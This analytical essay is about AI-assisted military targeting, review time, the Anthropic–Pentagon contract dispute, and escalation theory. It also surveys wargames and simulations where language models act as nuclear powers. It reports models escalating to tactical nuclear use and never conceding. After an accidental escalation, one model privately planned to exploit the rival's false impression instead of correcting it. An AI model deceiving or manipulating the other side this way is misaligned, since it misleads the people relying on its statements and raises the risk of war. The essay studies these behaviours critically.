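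If so, the important human decision was choosing the threshold. A commander who accepts a lower confidence level approves many strikes at once, including mistaken ones, without looking at any particular person. He may have had days to decide rather than 20 seconds, but he could not have known who the people were.

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent shortages of time from those that commanders induce. Leaders warned of a nuclear launch face an inherent shortage, since a missile can arrive in under 30 minutes. In Gaza, by contrast, a source told +972 that superiors judged officers by how many targets they produced. If the reports are accurate, commanders could have ended the shortage there with an order.

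### A five-second minimum

ARI wants Congress to require by law at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the resulting strike. Commanders could waive the rule for operational need, but would have to notify Congress. The rule would exclude defences against incoming munitions, such as Israel's Trophy, which responds within milliseconds to protect tanks from rockets. The military services could require longer reviews where civilians are present or the target is ambiguous.

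The five-second figure comes mostly from research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal picture of a situation. Their understanding improves until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less and less, and five is the middle of that range. For an upper limit, ARI cites a combat identification study in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made soldiers worse at telling friend from foe. However, that study measured the effect of outdated information, not of having ten seconds to think.

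The driving evidence may not apply to targeting either. ARI's source is a 2017 laboratory study by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter. They showed 34 people animated traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to recreate the scene by placing cars on a plan of the road. Their accuracy in placing the cars levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgments of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20. Judging positions is mostly perception, the first level of awareness, but a driver also needs speeds to project where the cars will go, so even on a road, five seconds allows little more than that first level.

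Targeting is harder than driving in other ways. A driver looks at the road, while an officer often looks at symbols from the same software that recommended the strike. An opponent may also disguise a boat, which other drivers rarely do with their cars. Most importantly, a driver doesn't have to know why the car ahead is there, but an officer's decision often depends on why a boat is approaching. Staring at the screen for longer may not answer that, so somebody has to call the boat or ask another ship. I would treat three seconds as decent evidence that some reviews are too short to mean anything, and five as a convenient number.

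ARI calls the minimum a precondition for judgment rather than a guarantee, and concedes that less than ten seconds was too little for the Patriot operator. The rule might not have applied to the Tornado, because the software classed the jet as an incoming missile and the exclusion for incoming munitions would probably have covered the shot. An exclusion based on the type of target can fail when the software misidentifies the target.

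The main objection to a delay is that an opponent without one can act faster. The Cipher Brief piece describes human review as both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage, and calls rubber-stamping the worst arrangement because it slows the system without making it safer. For most strikes, though, a five-second delay barely slows the process. In the illustrative kill chain with analysis fifty times faster, it would add less than half a percent to the 17-minute total.

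The objection is much stronger when an attack is massed. If fifty armed uncrewed boats approach a fleet and one operator must consider each in turn, the last approval comes after more than four minutes. The navy could let one approval cover all fifty, but the operator would then have a tenth of a second per boat. It could also use the waiver, but would probably do so in the kind of crisis where a mistake would matter most.

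### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

While ARI was proposing a law, the Pentagon and Anthropic were disputing whether a supplier could set limits by contract. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its usage restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

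Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met with Anthropic on February 24, 2026. He called its concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that partially autonomous weapons were vital to defending democracies and that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he said that today's frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had not accepted his company's offer of joint research to improve reliability. He acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

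The government argues that a supplier that sets conditions on the military's use of its technology takes a share in command. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that the military needed full access to models in its sensitive systems, and that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

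The courts have split over the two designations of Anthropic. On August 27 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She noted that Anthropic had no access to its models once the Pentagon deployed them. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Both courts could be right about the technology, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a task without anyone at the company intervening.

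Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would, but it seems not to have decided by early December. The Pentagon did not wait for the courts. Vincent (2026) reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that it was due to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

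Neither Anthropic's terms nor the Pentagon's would set how long a person must have to think before approving a strike. Anthropic's restriction concerned weapons that take people out of the loop entirely, so it would not have stopped an officer from approving Claude-assisted targets every few seconds. The court order also describes the restriction as purely contractual, since Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term would leave the matter to the law and to Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate" human judgment but sets no minimum time.

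### Explaining the strike to the other side

When a rival's ministry calls after a strike, it will want to know why the strike happened and whether it will happen again. The officials who answer can only pass on what their own operators understood. In the strait, the officer can report that the software classed the boat as an attacker and that she agreed. The log shows the score and the time of her approval, but if she had no time to consider alternatives, it will contain none. If the software uses machine learning, its engineers may also be unable to work out why the boat scored so highly.

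If Blue answered honestly, it would then tell Red that software had ranked Red's radar second on a list and an officer had approved the strike. That would do little to reassure Red's leaders, since the same software is still ranking targets. Blue's officials might prefer to work out a better reason afterwards, but that takes time, and Red will trust the next message less if its sensor records contradict that reason.

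If the officer had written a short note before she fired, saying what she saw, what she thought it meant and what she expected Red to do, the ministry would have had something to read out at 02:50. She may not have had time to write one about the boat, which was closing on her ship. But the radar was on land and was not moving, and with another ten minutes she could have asked what else Red used it for.

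## When does acting faster give an advantage, and how does it make crises unstable?

Of the two strikes the Blue officer approved, only the one on the boat was urgent, because Blue might have lost a ship by waiting. The officer could have delayed the strike on the radar. Acting faster is an advantage only in military tasks where the harm from waiting would outweigh the value of what could be learned in the meantime.

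### Where speed pays

Acting faster gives the clearest advantage in missile defence, where a ship's crew may have only a minute or two between detecting an anti-ship missile and its impact. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes the close defence of ships, bases and vehicles as one of the limited areas where combat is already too fast to manage without automation. A gun that fires only at objects heading for the ship also gives a rival little reason to attack sooner.

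Speed helps against targets that move, but the gains shrink as analysis gets faster. If a launcher parks for 30 minutes, the illustrative 120-minute kill chain would strike 90 minutes after it left. With analysis ten times faster, the strike would land just in time. With analysis fifty times faster, it would destroy the same launcher only about eight minutes sooner. Real launchers stay for varying periods, so the extra speed would catch a few more of them.

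Speed is most valuable for destroying launchers before they fire, because Blue's ships then have fewer missiles to shoot down. The economist Thomas Schelling made the same point about aircraft in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in the Isegoria blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it can win* (2026). If one plane can destroy 45 on an airfield, catching the enemy on the ground can be decisive, while having more planes is only a modest advantage. But Red's commanders can work this out too, and if they expect to lose their launchers early, they have a reason to fire them sooner.

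### The military case for tempo

Many officers treat speed as an advantage in its own right. The best-known argument for this comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist. He described combat as a contest in which each side repeatedly observes, orients (makes sense of what it has observed), decides and acts, a cycle officers call the OODA loop. A side that completes the cycle faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished responding to the previous one. The opponent's decisions are then out of date, and after enough rounds its commanders no longer understand what is happening.

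A force that sees and shoots first loses fewer of its own people and can beat a larger force that consistently reacts more slowly. Speed may also prevent wars, since a government that expects to lose its launchers within minutes of deploying them has less reason to start one. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, mostly warns about haste but accepts that faster warning can strengthen deterrence and that delay sometimes carries unacceptable risks.

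It is also hard for a military to opt out alone. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the Pentagon would respond if competitors let machines make decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

But Boyd's argument is about winning a fight that has already started, when Blue wants to confuse Red's commanders. In a crisis, Blue wants Red's leaders to understand that it fired at one boat and is not planning a larger attack. They can hardly do that if Blue changes the situation every six minutes. Blue's own leaders may not keep up either. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* raises the possibility that forces could act faster than their own government can make decisions, which would make a war harder to limit or end.

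The advantage also depends on how fast the opponent acts. If Blue and Red both cut their kill chains from 120 minutes to 25, neither gains on the other, and each has 95 fewer minutes to discover a mistake.

### Where speed does not pay

Speed matters much less if a military's forces can survive an attack. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), an essay on accidental war, Schelling wrote that a side can wait for better evidence if it neither gains by striking an hour sooner nor loses by striking an hour later. He had in mind weapons such as missile submarines, which an enemy cannot easily find and which will be just as useful tomorrow. He contrasted them with forces that survive only if their commanders react to a warning within minutes. Those commanders have to choose between risking a war over a false alarm and risking the loss of the force.

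Large numbers can have a similar effect. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagined that one side needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate and that each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to cut it below 100. If the defender has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if the defender has 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400. The defender does worse if each attacking missile carries several warheads, as many later ones did. Still, the example suggests that a few hundred cheap launchers scattered along a coast could calm a crisis more than a few expensive ones would, even if software finds each of them quickly.

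AI could weaken this protection by making forces easier to find. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that advanced AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers, but also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts. Fearon may be right about the technology, but Rendall and his co-authors point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

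Faster detection also does little to reveal what a rival intends. In May 2024, shortly after Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, took office, China held exercises around the island. Taiwan could see the ships and aircraft, but as RSIS notes, governments still had to judge whether they were a political signal, an act of coercion or preparation for war. Better sensors would have let Taiwan count the ships sooner, but not determine their purpose. A quick military response could also have changed China's intentions. For example, Beijing might have interpreted extra surveillance flights as the start of targeting.

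Speed is no help with bad data either, since a faster process only moves an error like the outdated Minab record along sooner.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Speed is most dangerous when each side believes that the other also needs to act quickly. Schelling explained this with the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot in self-defence because he thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and the burglar may do the same because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot.

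Schelling then asked whether two rational sides could reason themselves into a war like this. He valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, falling victim to one at −0.5, and simultaneous attacks at 0. He also gave each side a known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through accident or irrationality. If that probability is 20% for both, both hold back, even though each knows the danger. If it is 80% for one side and 20% for the other, both attack. The 20% side attacks in self-defence, and the 80% side attacks because it expects this. With these values, mutual fear adds nothing to the original danger if both probabilities are below 50%, but war is certain if either is above 50%.

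Fear builds gradually when both sides rely on imperfect warning systems. A system may mistake a plane for a seagull or a seagull for a plane, and on a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A more worried government will demand less evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. That increases the danger to its rival, which may then demand less evidence too. Depending on the size of these effects, the fear either levels off or keeps growing.

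Targeting software gives commanders a setting of this kind. As tension rises, Blue can lower the score at which its software classes a boat as an attacker. Red's captains cannot see the setting, but they may notice Blue's ships reacting to them more aggressively and lower their own threshold. Schelling thought both sides would be better off with less sensitive systems. He also saw that an agreement would be hard to enforce, because neither side can easily observe how much evidence the other requires.

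Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, as quoted by the blog Athenarium, calls the premium on haste "the greatest piece of mischief that can be introduced into military forces". His main historical example was 1914, when continental armies mobilized by rail on timetables that were very hard to interrupt. A country preparing to defend itself took the same steps as one preparing to attack.

He saw a similar trap in bombers that take off on warning. If their commanders recall them, they land low on fuel, with tired crews, and are more vulnerable than before they left. Leaders therefore have a reason to go ahead with the attack while the bombers are in the air. A swarm of armed drones with four hours of battery life would put a commander in much the same position.

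### Offence, defence and bargaining

In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer put others in danger, is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. He also distinguished the cost of building defences from the question that matters most in a crisis, which is whether a state is better off striking first with the forces it already has or absorbing the other side's attack.

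At the outbreak of the First World War, Europe's armies rushed to attack because they believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilization. Their governments' navies faced the same crisis but prepared to defend themselves, because they knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns protected the enemy's ports. Trenches and machine guns soon showed that the armies were wrong about the advantage of moving first, but believing in it had been enough to make them rush.

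It is unclear whether AI-assisted targeting favours attackers or defenders. Software that finds launchers quickly helps an attacker disarm its opponent, but software that finds ships quickly helps an island's defenders sink an invasion fleet. The same program can do both, and a rival cannot tell which task it is for. By Jervis's second test, whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, this is destabilising whichever side the technology favours.

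In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon asked why two sides fight a costly war instead of agreeing on a settlement that both prefer. One answer is that a large enough first-move advantage leaves no settlement that both will keep. Suppose Blue and Red dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. Each has an even chance of winning, whoever starts.

Fighting is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each side, so any division that gives both of them more than 30 beats war. Now let the side that strikes first win 65% of the time. Striking first is worth 65 − 20 = 45, and only divisions between 45 and 55 keep the peace. At 75%, striking first is worth 55 to each of them, and no division of 100 gives both sides more than 55. In general, peace is possible only if

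*p*<sub>first</sub> − *p*<sub>second</sub> < *c*<sub>Blue</sub> + *c*<sub>Red</sub>

where the left side is the difference between a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it is struck first, and the right side is the two states' costs of war as shares of the prize.

Neither side in this example has misunderstood anything. Each could call the other, say honestly that it would like peace, and still be tempted to attack after the call, which limits what a hotline can do. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page on the theory, says that first-strike advantages rarely outweigh the costs of war, so this kind of war should be rare. Advantages too small to outweigh those costs still narrow the range of deals both sides would accept and make wars with other causes more likely.

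### How much is a reply worth?

Most of the time, then, some peaceful outcome is better for both sides, and the danger is that one of them wrongly believes an attack is coming. To measure that danger, Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, defined the "critical risk" as the probability of attack above which a government would rather strike than wait.

In an invented example, Blue loses 0 if peace holds, 40 if it strikes first and 100 if it is struck first, so its first-move advantage is 60. If Blue thinks Red will attack with probability *p*, its expected loss is 100*p* if it holds fire and 40 if it strikes. The two are equal when *p* is 0.4, which is Blue's critical risk. At *p* = 0.5, holding fire has an expected loss of 50, so striking looks better, even though there is a 50% chance that Red has no plan to attack.

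A hotline gives Blue another option, which is to ask Red and wait for a truthful reply. If no attack is coming, the reply makes that clear and Blue pays nothing. If one is coming, there is a chance *r* that it lands before the reply, which costs Blue 100. Otherwise the reply comes in time, and Blue strikes first at a cost of 40. On average,

cost of waiting = 0.5 × (100*r* + 40(1 − *r*)) = 20 + 30*r*

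At *r* = 0.2, Blue's loss from waiting is 26, much less than the 40 from striking. The losses are equal when *r* is two-thirds. Above that, the attack is so likely to arrive before the answer that Blue loses less by striking.

Assume that an attack, if one is coming, is equally likely to land at any moment within a certain window. Then *r* is the reply time divided by the length of the window, or 1 if the reply takes longer than the window.

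| Window for the attack | Time to get a reply | *r* | Cost of waiting | Better choice (striking costs 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | 3 hours | 0.20 | 26 | Wait |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 0.50 | 35 | Wait |
| 4 hours | 3 hours | 0.75 | 42.5 | Strike |
| 4 hours | 1 hour | 0.25 | 27.5 | Wait |
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 0.50 | 35 | Wait |

If a reply takes three hours, Blue does better to wait as long as the window is longer than four and a half hours. Faster weapons and faster targeting shrink the window, and a slow ministry uses up more of it. But a two-hour window with a one-hour reply is no worse for Blue than a six-hour window with a three-hour reply. Faster attacks therefore make the hotline lose its value only if replies don't speed up too.

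Blue's level of alarm matters too. At *p* = 0.8, Blue should wait only if *r* is below one-sixth, so a three-hour reply would need a window longer than 18 hours. A call is therefore most useful before leaders are nearly convinced that an attack is coming.

### Changing the costs

Faster targeting may also change these costs. If Blue's software helps it destroy more of Red's launchers on the ground, striking first might cost Blue only 30 instead of 40. If Red has similar software, being struck first might cost Blue 120 instead of 100. Blue's critical risk then falls from 40% to 25%. At *p* = 0.5, the reply must now arrive before the attack at least two times in three, up from one time in three, so a reply that takes three hours needs a nine-hour window.

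Survivable forces reduce the pressure to strike first. If Blue spreads its aircraft over many airfields, so that it would lose 60 instead of 100 if struck first, its expected loss from holding fire at *p* = 0.5 is 30. That is less than the 40 it would lose by striking, so Blue would hold fire even if nobody answered the hotline. Its critical risk rises to 67%.

Blue also benefits if Red's forces are hard to destroy. If enough of them would survive to hit back, Blue might lose 70 by striking first, which makes striking a poor choice at *p* = 0.5. Red also has less to fear from waiting. Schelling compared the two sides to business partners who don't trust each other and put separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

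Ellsberg used a plan to put slow, unprotected US missiles in Europe as an example of a mistake. The missiles would have added little to American retaliation, because a surprise attack could destroy them, but they would have made an American first strike more damaging. Washington would have had more to gain from striking first, so Moscow would have had more to fear from waiting. A few exposed launchers with fast, precise missiles in range of a rival's coast have the same defect today.

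### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that the reply is truthful and that Blue can tell. If an attacker always denied its plans and Blue always believed it, waiting would carry a loss of 50, the same as holding fire without a phone. Schelling was hopeful because, when neither side intends to attack, both badly want to convey the truth in time. But wanting to convey the truth does not by itself give the other side a good reason to believe it.

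The model also assumes that Blue can still strike first for 40 after waiting, although Red may have moved its launchers by then. It keeps *p* fixed, but in a real crisis an unanswered call could frighten Blue more than no call. If Red is making the same calculation, Blue's preparations may raise Red's estimate of the chance of an attack, and Red's preparations may then raise Blue's.

Real governments can do more than strike or wait. A frigate can turn away, and an air force can scatter its planes. RSIS suggests asking whether a response is visible to others and whether it is reversible. These questions are a sensible guide to using speed in a crisis, because Blue can check its data, wake its ministers and call Red as fast as it likes without giving Red a new reason to shoot.

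The hotline could not have saved the first ships in the strait, because the two sides exchanged fire every six minutes and an informed answer took three hours. That made *r* practically 1. But if Red needed a day to prepare an attack on the mainland, a three-hour reply would have given an *r* of 0.125, and Blue's leaders would have had good reason to wait for the call at 05:10 before deciding whether to bomb Red's airfields.

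## What do wargames, simulations and past accidents show about fast escalation?

The numbers in Blue's choice between waiting and striking were invented, and there seems to be no public record of a real crisis between two militaries with automated targeting that could provide better ones. Researchers have instead run wargames with experienced officials, had language models play rival heads of state, and reconstructed incidents in which warning computers falsely reported nuclear attacks.

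Wargames, simulations and past false alarms each give incomplete evidence about fast escalation. Wargames have human players, but the designers decide how the machines behave. Simulations with language models can be run hundreds of times, but the results are much better evidence of how the models behave than of how generals would. The false alarms involved real officers and real weapons, but each happened on only one side, with the computers of forty years ago.

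### The idea of a flash war

Analysts worry most about a "flash war", in which automated systems provoke each other faster than people can react. The term comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, which lasted minutes.

Two rules that each look cautious and work well in tests could together cause fast escalation. In an invented example, Blue's software keeps 20% more armed drones over the strait than it counts on Red's side, and Red's software keeps 10% more than it counts on Blue's. Each time both systems respond, the number of drones on each side grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. If each round takes a minute and Red starts with ten drones, it has about 160 ten minutes later. If either side also has a rule that allows fire at any drone that comes too close, the sky is now crowded enough that some drone will trigger it.

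The numbers grow whenever the product of the two multipliers is above 1. Blue's engineers can't discover this by testing their own software, because the product depends on a rule that only Red knows. The example exaggerates, since navies run out of drones and an admiral may well notice a problem before the tenth minute. But no one in the example has the role of the officers in the strait, who approved every missile.

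Nobody seems to have documented a flash war. This is only slightly reassuring, because a flash war would require two rivals with automated forces close together in a crisis, and that has rarely happened.

### What people did in wargames

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, tested the idea with human players for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game, which Wong described in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China was the dominant regional power, the US, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. The team had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy only each other and that nobody would care much. Instead, the fighting escalated until people died, which Wong said made it "a different game".

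The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also switched their systems to different autonomy settings to show resolve. This is risky because the setting that shows the most resolve may also leave people the least time to change their minds. The RAND team concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an adversary's signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

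One exploratory game can show how such escalation might unfold, but not how likely it is. In any game of this kind, the machines' behaviour depends on the organizers' rules and rulings.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a game that was more like an experiment. In early 2023, CSIS recruited 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience. The players led Green, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups with identical briefings, except that only one group knew how far Purple had built AI into its military.

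The crisis lasted three rounds. CSIS had scripted Purple to escalate whatever the players did, but the players didn't know this. Purple first pressured Orange, then hit an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's advisers. Finally, it attacked Green's airfields, ports and early-warning radars while threatening to use nuclear weapons.

CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on most measures, including the mix of diplomatic, economic and military responses, how severe those responses were, and how players rated the nuclear risk. It concluded that AI "does not pose risks on its own".

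The game can't support that conclusion. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the game compared players who knew about it with players who didn't. CSIS partly concedes this when it proposes a future group with no AI at all. With about 15 players in each group, a test also reliably detects only very large effects. If each player counts once, the difference would have to be about 20% of one group against 70% of the other.

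The only significant difference came in the third round, when the fighting had become serious and players who knew little about Purple's AI retaliated more forcefully. Some called this "escalating to de-escalate". In the first round, these players had also wanted more diplomatic contact with Purple to clear up their uncertainty.

RAND and CSIS disagree about whether AI is inherently dangerous in a crisis, but their games tested different things. In the RAND game, autonomous systems acted at speed and players had to deal with the results. In the CSIS game, Purple's AI was a paragraph in an intelligence estimate, and players could discuss each move. CSIS says there will "almost certainly be a human in the loop", and that software trained on past crises would rarely predict war because wars are rare. But a human in the loop doesn't help much if they have only seconds to act. The argument about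 prediction is fair for warning software, but it doesn't apply to a drone that fires at anything within a set distance, because the drone isn't predicting war.

The CSIS players wanted extra surveillance flights to see what Purple was doing, but worried that Purple's automated warning systems might treat the flights as preparation for an attack, a problem that also appears in the flash war example. They mostly decided the risk was worth taking and hoped direct messages would reduce it. Some also warned against attacking Purple's communications, since software cut off from new information would give Purple's leaders worse advice.

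According to Breaking Defense, Tom Shugart of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, convened a game about uncrewed craft and concluded that the existing US–Chinese rules for encounters at sea and in the air don't fit them. Some rules require precautions that an uncrewed boat by definition can't take, such as keeping a lookout. Others cover only crewed vessels and aircraft. If Blue and Red had similar rules, the faulty boat might have broken none of them, and Blue's captain would have had no agreed standard for judging whether its behaviour was hostile.

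### Language models as heads of state

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the study that started much of the argument about language models. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), five models, all now obsolete, each ran a world of eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All of them escalated, sometimes suddenly, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one without the usual training in which people score a model's answers.

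Elbaum and Panter thought that the simulated nations escalated partly because the models playing them had not been instructed to be careful. They rebuilt the game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times from a neutral start. Each action earned points, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike.

| Change to the standard game | Average escalation score | Reduction |
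|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Half the usual randomness in the model's output | 3.96 | 38% |
| Almost no randomness | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to write down de-escalation strategies first | 2.76 | 57% |

In the standard game, the eight nations took about six nuclear actions across the ten runs, and with the de-escalation instruction they took none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

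The reductions are impressive for so little effort, but if fewer than fifty words can more than halve a model's aggression, different wording could presumably increase it. A commander who asks for "decisive options" may do this without knowing it. The study also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a nation that did nothing would have scored well. Every version still escalated over the two weeks, though less steeply.

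In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a newer experiment with much more capable models. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne scored them on a scale that ended at 1,000.

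At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when it was losing badly. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which included threats, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

### What a deadline changed

Nine of Payne's games had no stated deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve set a turn by which the dispute had to end. The models' records against each other differed a great deal between the two sets of games.

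| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Adding a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. Without a deadline, it signaled and showed restraint, and lost. The median of its highest move in each game was 175, the score for nuclear posturing. With a deadline, the median was 900, above the score for an explicit threat of strategic nuclear attack. In one game, it appeared hesitant for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, just before the end. Its opponent, Gemini, had treated that hesitation as a reason to expect a conventional attack.

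The deadline limited the number of turns but gave the models as much time to consider the last move as the first, so this isn't evidence that time pressure makes AI reckless. The deadline did mean that a losing position would soon become permanent. Payne also acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. GPT-5.2's games with deadlines included a threat to its regime's survival and a fear of a first strike, while those without included a test of an alliance.

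The scoring also rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game outright. On the final turn, a gamble could not be punished in a later round. Real crises contain deadlines with a similar effect, such as an ultimatum or a launcher that is about to move. A hotline can help in such cases only if the two sides use it to postpone the deadline.

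Payne's games also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace it with one up to three steps worse, and only that side knew it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of games. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action, which an accident escalated.

Each model issued a public statement every turn and could have used it to explain an accident, but some looked for an advantage instead. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote privately that its rival "may now believe I am willing to escalate unpredictably", and Gemini planned to exploit the same impression in another game. This result is useful for designing an AI incident channel, because a government whose drone has misfired may also find that its rival is suddenly more cautious, and be in no hurry to correct the rival's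 mistaken impression.

### Where the escalation comes from

Researchers disagree about why the models behave like this. Payne suspects that training by human feedback makes GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that pressure can overcome this reluctance. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect the cause is the models' training text. Books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials voice their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the training text.

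League and Dawson (2026) suggest in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that a wargame's rules are responsible for AI escalation. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, they put two AI-led nuclear powers in a border crisis and let them set their own goals and describe their own moves. The two avoided war, though they held nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, the two again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear weapons were launched only when they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

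League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and can't say which of the differences from Payne's game mattered. Payne's scoring rule makes their suggestion plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat within 16 turns under the same rules. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying goals and move lists separately. This experiment would be inexpensive and would answer much of the question.

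None of this reveals much about human leaders. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat a contest between models as a wargame, because wargames exist to study human judgment. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared people and models directly by giving a fictional US–China crisis to 107 national security experts and to simulated players run by language models. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the people.

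### From playing a president to helping a staff

No military is proposing to let a language model make a president's decisions. Elbaum and Panter describe a more realistic use, in which a staff officer at US European Command gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. Payne's results transfer poorly to this case. A model in his game had to choose a move every turn, had a rival to beat and bore no consequences. The officer wants a list of options, can ask for another, and knows things the model doesn't, such as what the ambassador heard last week. She can also reject the list, and several people will debate her recommendation before anyone acts.

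The models' habits could still affect the decision through the list of options. If a model that never makes concessions as a player also leaves them out as an adviser, the commander may never see that option, and nobody will notice, because a missing option doesn't look like a mistake. Rautenbach warns in *Play to prevent* that automation bias and complacency will lead people to accept aggressive advice. In the West Point experiment, cadets accepted about one wrong recommendation in twelve, but they could check the advice against a picture, which isn't possible with a prediction of Red's intentions.

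To test this, researchers would have to give the same crisis to many human staffs, some with a model's help and some without, under real time limits, and compare how far they escalate and when they first try to contact the other side. None of the studies above did that.

### Two alarms a week

The best evidence of how people act when they have only minutes to decide comes from the US missile warning system. Satellites detected the heat of a launch, and radars confirmed it minutes later. When something looked suspicious, duty officers at several command posts joined a conference call. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the system after two false alarms in June 1980. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted 147 calls about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, nearly two a week. Four led to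 a second, more senior conference, and none reached the third level, which would have brought in the president.

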